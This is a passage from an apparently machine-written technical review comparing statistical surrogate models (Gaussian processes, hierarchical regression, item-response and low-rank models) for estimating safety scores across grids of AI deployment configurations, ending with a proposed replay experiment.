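Choosing informative runs estimated average performance with less effort than choosing runs at random, but was only marginally better at predicting the full range of outcomes. On the two real-robot datasets, it was generally better to pick a task and run every controller on it, which avoids repeated changes of setup. This supports grouping the runs in a configuration grid by model.

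Descriptions of the tasks helped prediction, but ordinary text embeddings put too much weight on nouns, so two tasks with the same object had similar embeddings even when the actions differed. The researchers therefore gave the verb's embedding most of the weight. Embeddings of system prompts could have the same weakness if they reflect the subject of a prompt more than its instructions. For the controllers, even representations fitted to the complete results were no better than random labels.

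### Regression, item-response and low-rank models

A hierarchical regression estimates an effect for each level and each pair of levels, and pulls poorly measured effects toward the average. If these effects have normal distributions, the regression makes the same predictions as a GP with main effects, pairwise interactions and zero correlation between different levels. Much of the default kernel for the 7,200-cell grid has this form. The GP can therefore improve on the regression only by using similarities between levels, such as the distance between temperatures, the order of the quantization formats, the groups of scaffolds and languages, or the text of the system prompts.

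Item-response models come from educational testing. The simplest one gives configuration $i$ a safety level $a_i$ and item $j$ a difficulty $d_j$:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{pass})=a_i-d_j$$

PromptEval, a 2024 method, used a model of this kind to estimate the spread of scores on a knowledge test across 100 differently worded prompt templates. It used only as many evaluations as testing two templates in full would take. This is close to the configuration problem, because each template acts as a cell. But a model with a single safety level per configuration can't represent a scaffold that makes one kind of item safer and another less safe, as map-reduce did.

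The item-response models in the *BayesAME* comparison did worse than a random average. Cordero Encinar and colleagues cite research finding that these methods need results from hundreds or thousands of past models to estimate item difficulties reliably.

Low-rank models allow several hidden abilities instead of one. Wu and colleagues give each evaluated model and each question a short list of numbers, and how well the two lists match determines the chance of a correct answer. With complete records for about 2,200 past models, the method needed a fifth to a quarter as many questions as random sampling. It was 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best competing method, even though the researchers picked that competitor after seeing the results. The advantage was modest when only 0.1% of the records were available.

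They also tried a benchmark with no past results, using the text of its questions and what they had learned from another benchmark. The gain there was at most 1.32 times. With no past results or other useful information, they expect no improvement over random sampling. Their correction for the average works with any prediction model, so a GP could replace the low-rank model.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also use past results, but compute intervals that stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops. They find that the intervals narrow more slowly when the predictions are inaccurate or when the method concentrates its choices on a few questions.

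### When each method should win

On the evidence so far, the best first choice depends on what testers already know about the grid.

| Situation | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average matters, and little is known about the cells | Random sampling | The estimate is unbiased without a surrogate |
| There are few enough cells to run all of them | Every cell, with fewer trials in each | No cell depends on a prediction |
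| Levels are unordered and pairwise interactions dominate | Hierarchical regression | A GP adds little without similarities between levels |
| Cells answer different items | Item-response model | It separates difficult items from unsafe configurations |
| Hundreds of earlier models have results in the same cells | Low-rank model or ridge regression | Past results show which cells vary together |
| Distances or groups predict the results, and each run is expensive | Gaussian process | It can use results from similar levels |

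Choosing runs sequentially is a separate decision from choosing a surrogate. It is most promising for finding dangerous cells, especially when most other cells are clearly on one side of the limit.

### The test that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a test of a GP with sequential design on a complete grid of deployment configurations scored for safety. Attributed Accuracy Assay used GPs on a grid, but for image classifiers. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) chose 572 training runs using GPs that took the model, the task and several training settings as inputs. The runs were meant to find the settings that scored best in a study of models' internal mechanisms, not to estimate the scores of untested settings.

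A replay experiment could fill this gap without any new calls to a model. An analyst would take a grid that somebody has already tested in full, hide all the results, and reveal them only as each method asks for them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* would supply 92 cells if the analyst treats its four benchmarks as a factor and leaves out Gemini's missing sycophancy results. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, with 72 system prompts and 13 models, has 936 combinations. The replay would work as follows:

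1. Split the items into two random halves, the same in every cell. One half supplies the runs and the other supplies the reference rates. Otherwise, the same lucky or unlucky trials would appear in both the estimate and the supposed truth.
2. Fix the kernels, likelihoods and first batches using one grid, then test them on another, so that nobody tunes a method on the results it has to predict.
3. Give every method the same budget, for example 10%, 20% or 40% of the available trials, and charge for setting up cells if the real evaluation would.
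4. Combine each surrogate with each way of choosing cells. The surrogates should include a constant, an additive regression, a regression with pairwise interactions, a low-rank model and the GP. The choices should be random, balanced and sequential.
5. Include a design that runs every cell with few trials, both on its own and with each surrogate smoothing the results.
6. Repeat the whole procedure at least 200 times with different starting cells and different splits.
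7. Measure the error in untested cells, the coverage of the 95% intervals, the number of cells on the wrong side of a limit and the error in the worst cell's rate. Allow for the noise in the reference rates.
8. Repeat the test with one entire level hidden, such as map-reduce, to see whether the intervals widen enough.

Testing every surrogate with every selection rule would show how much each contributes to any saving in runs. In ProEval's results, most of the saving came from the prior and a smaller part from choosing the items.

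Running every cell briefly may be the hardest baseline for a surrogate to beat. In the twenty-cell scaffold grid, the additive model's typical error was 4.6 points, no smaller than the standard error from directly running 97 trials in a cell.

A developer would have good reason to adopt the method if it matched the accuracy of the brief runs with half the budget and its intervals covered close to 95% of the untested cells. If the regression did equally well, the developer could use that instead. If the average error were low but the map-reduce results fell far outside their predicted intervals, the method would be unsafe for approving new scaffolds.

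The existing grids vary only two or three factors, so a replay on them can't show how large the higher-order interactions are. A small new grid with three models, three scaffolds, two temperatures, two quantizations, three system prompts and three languages would have 324 cells. At 300 trials per cell and $0.10 per trial, testing it in full would cost about $9,700, plus setup. Other researchers could then replay their own methods on the same results.
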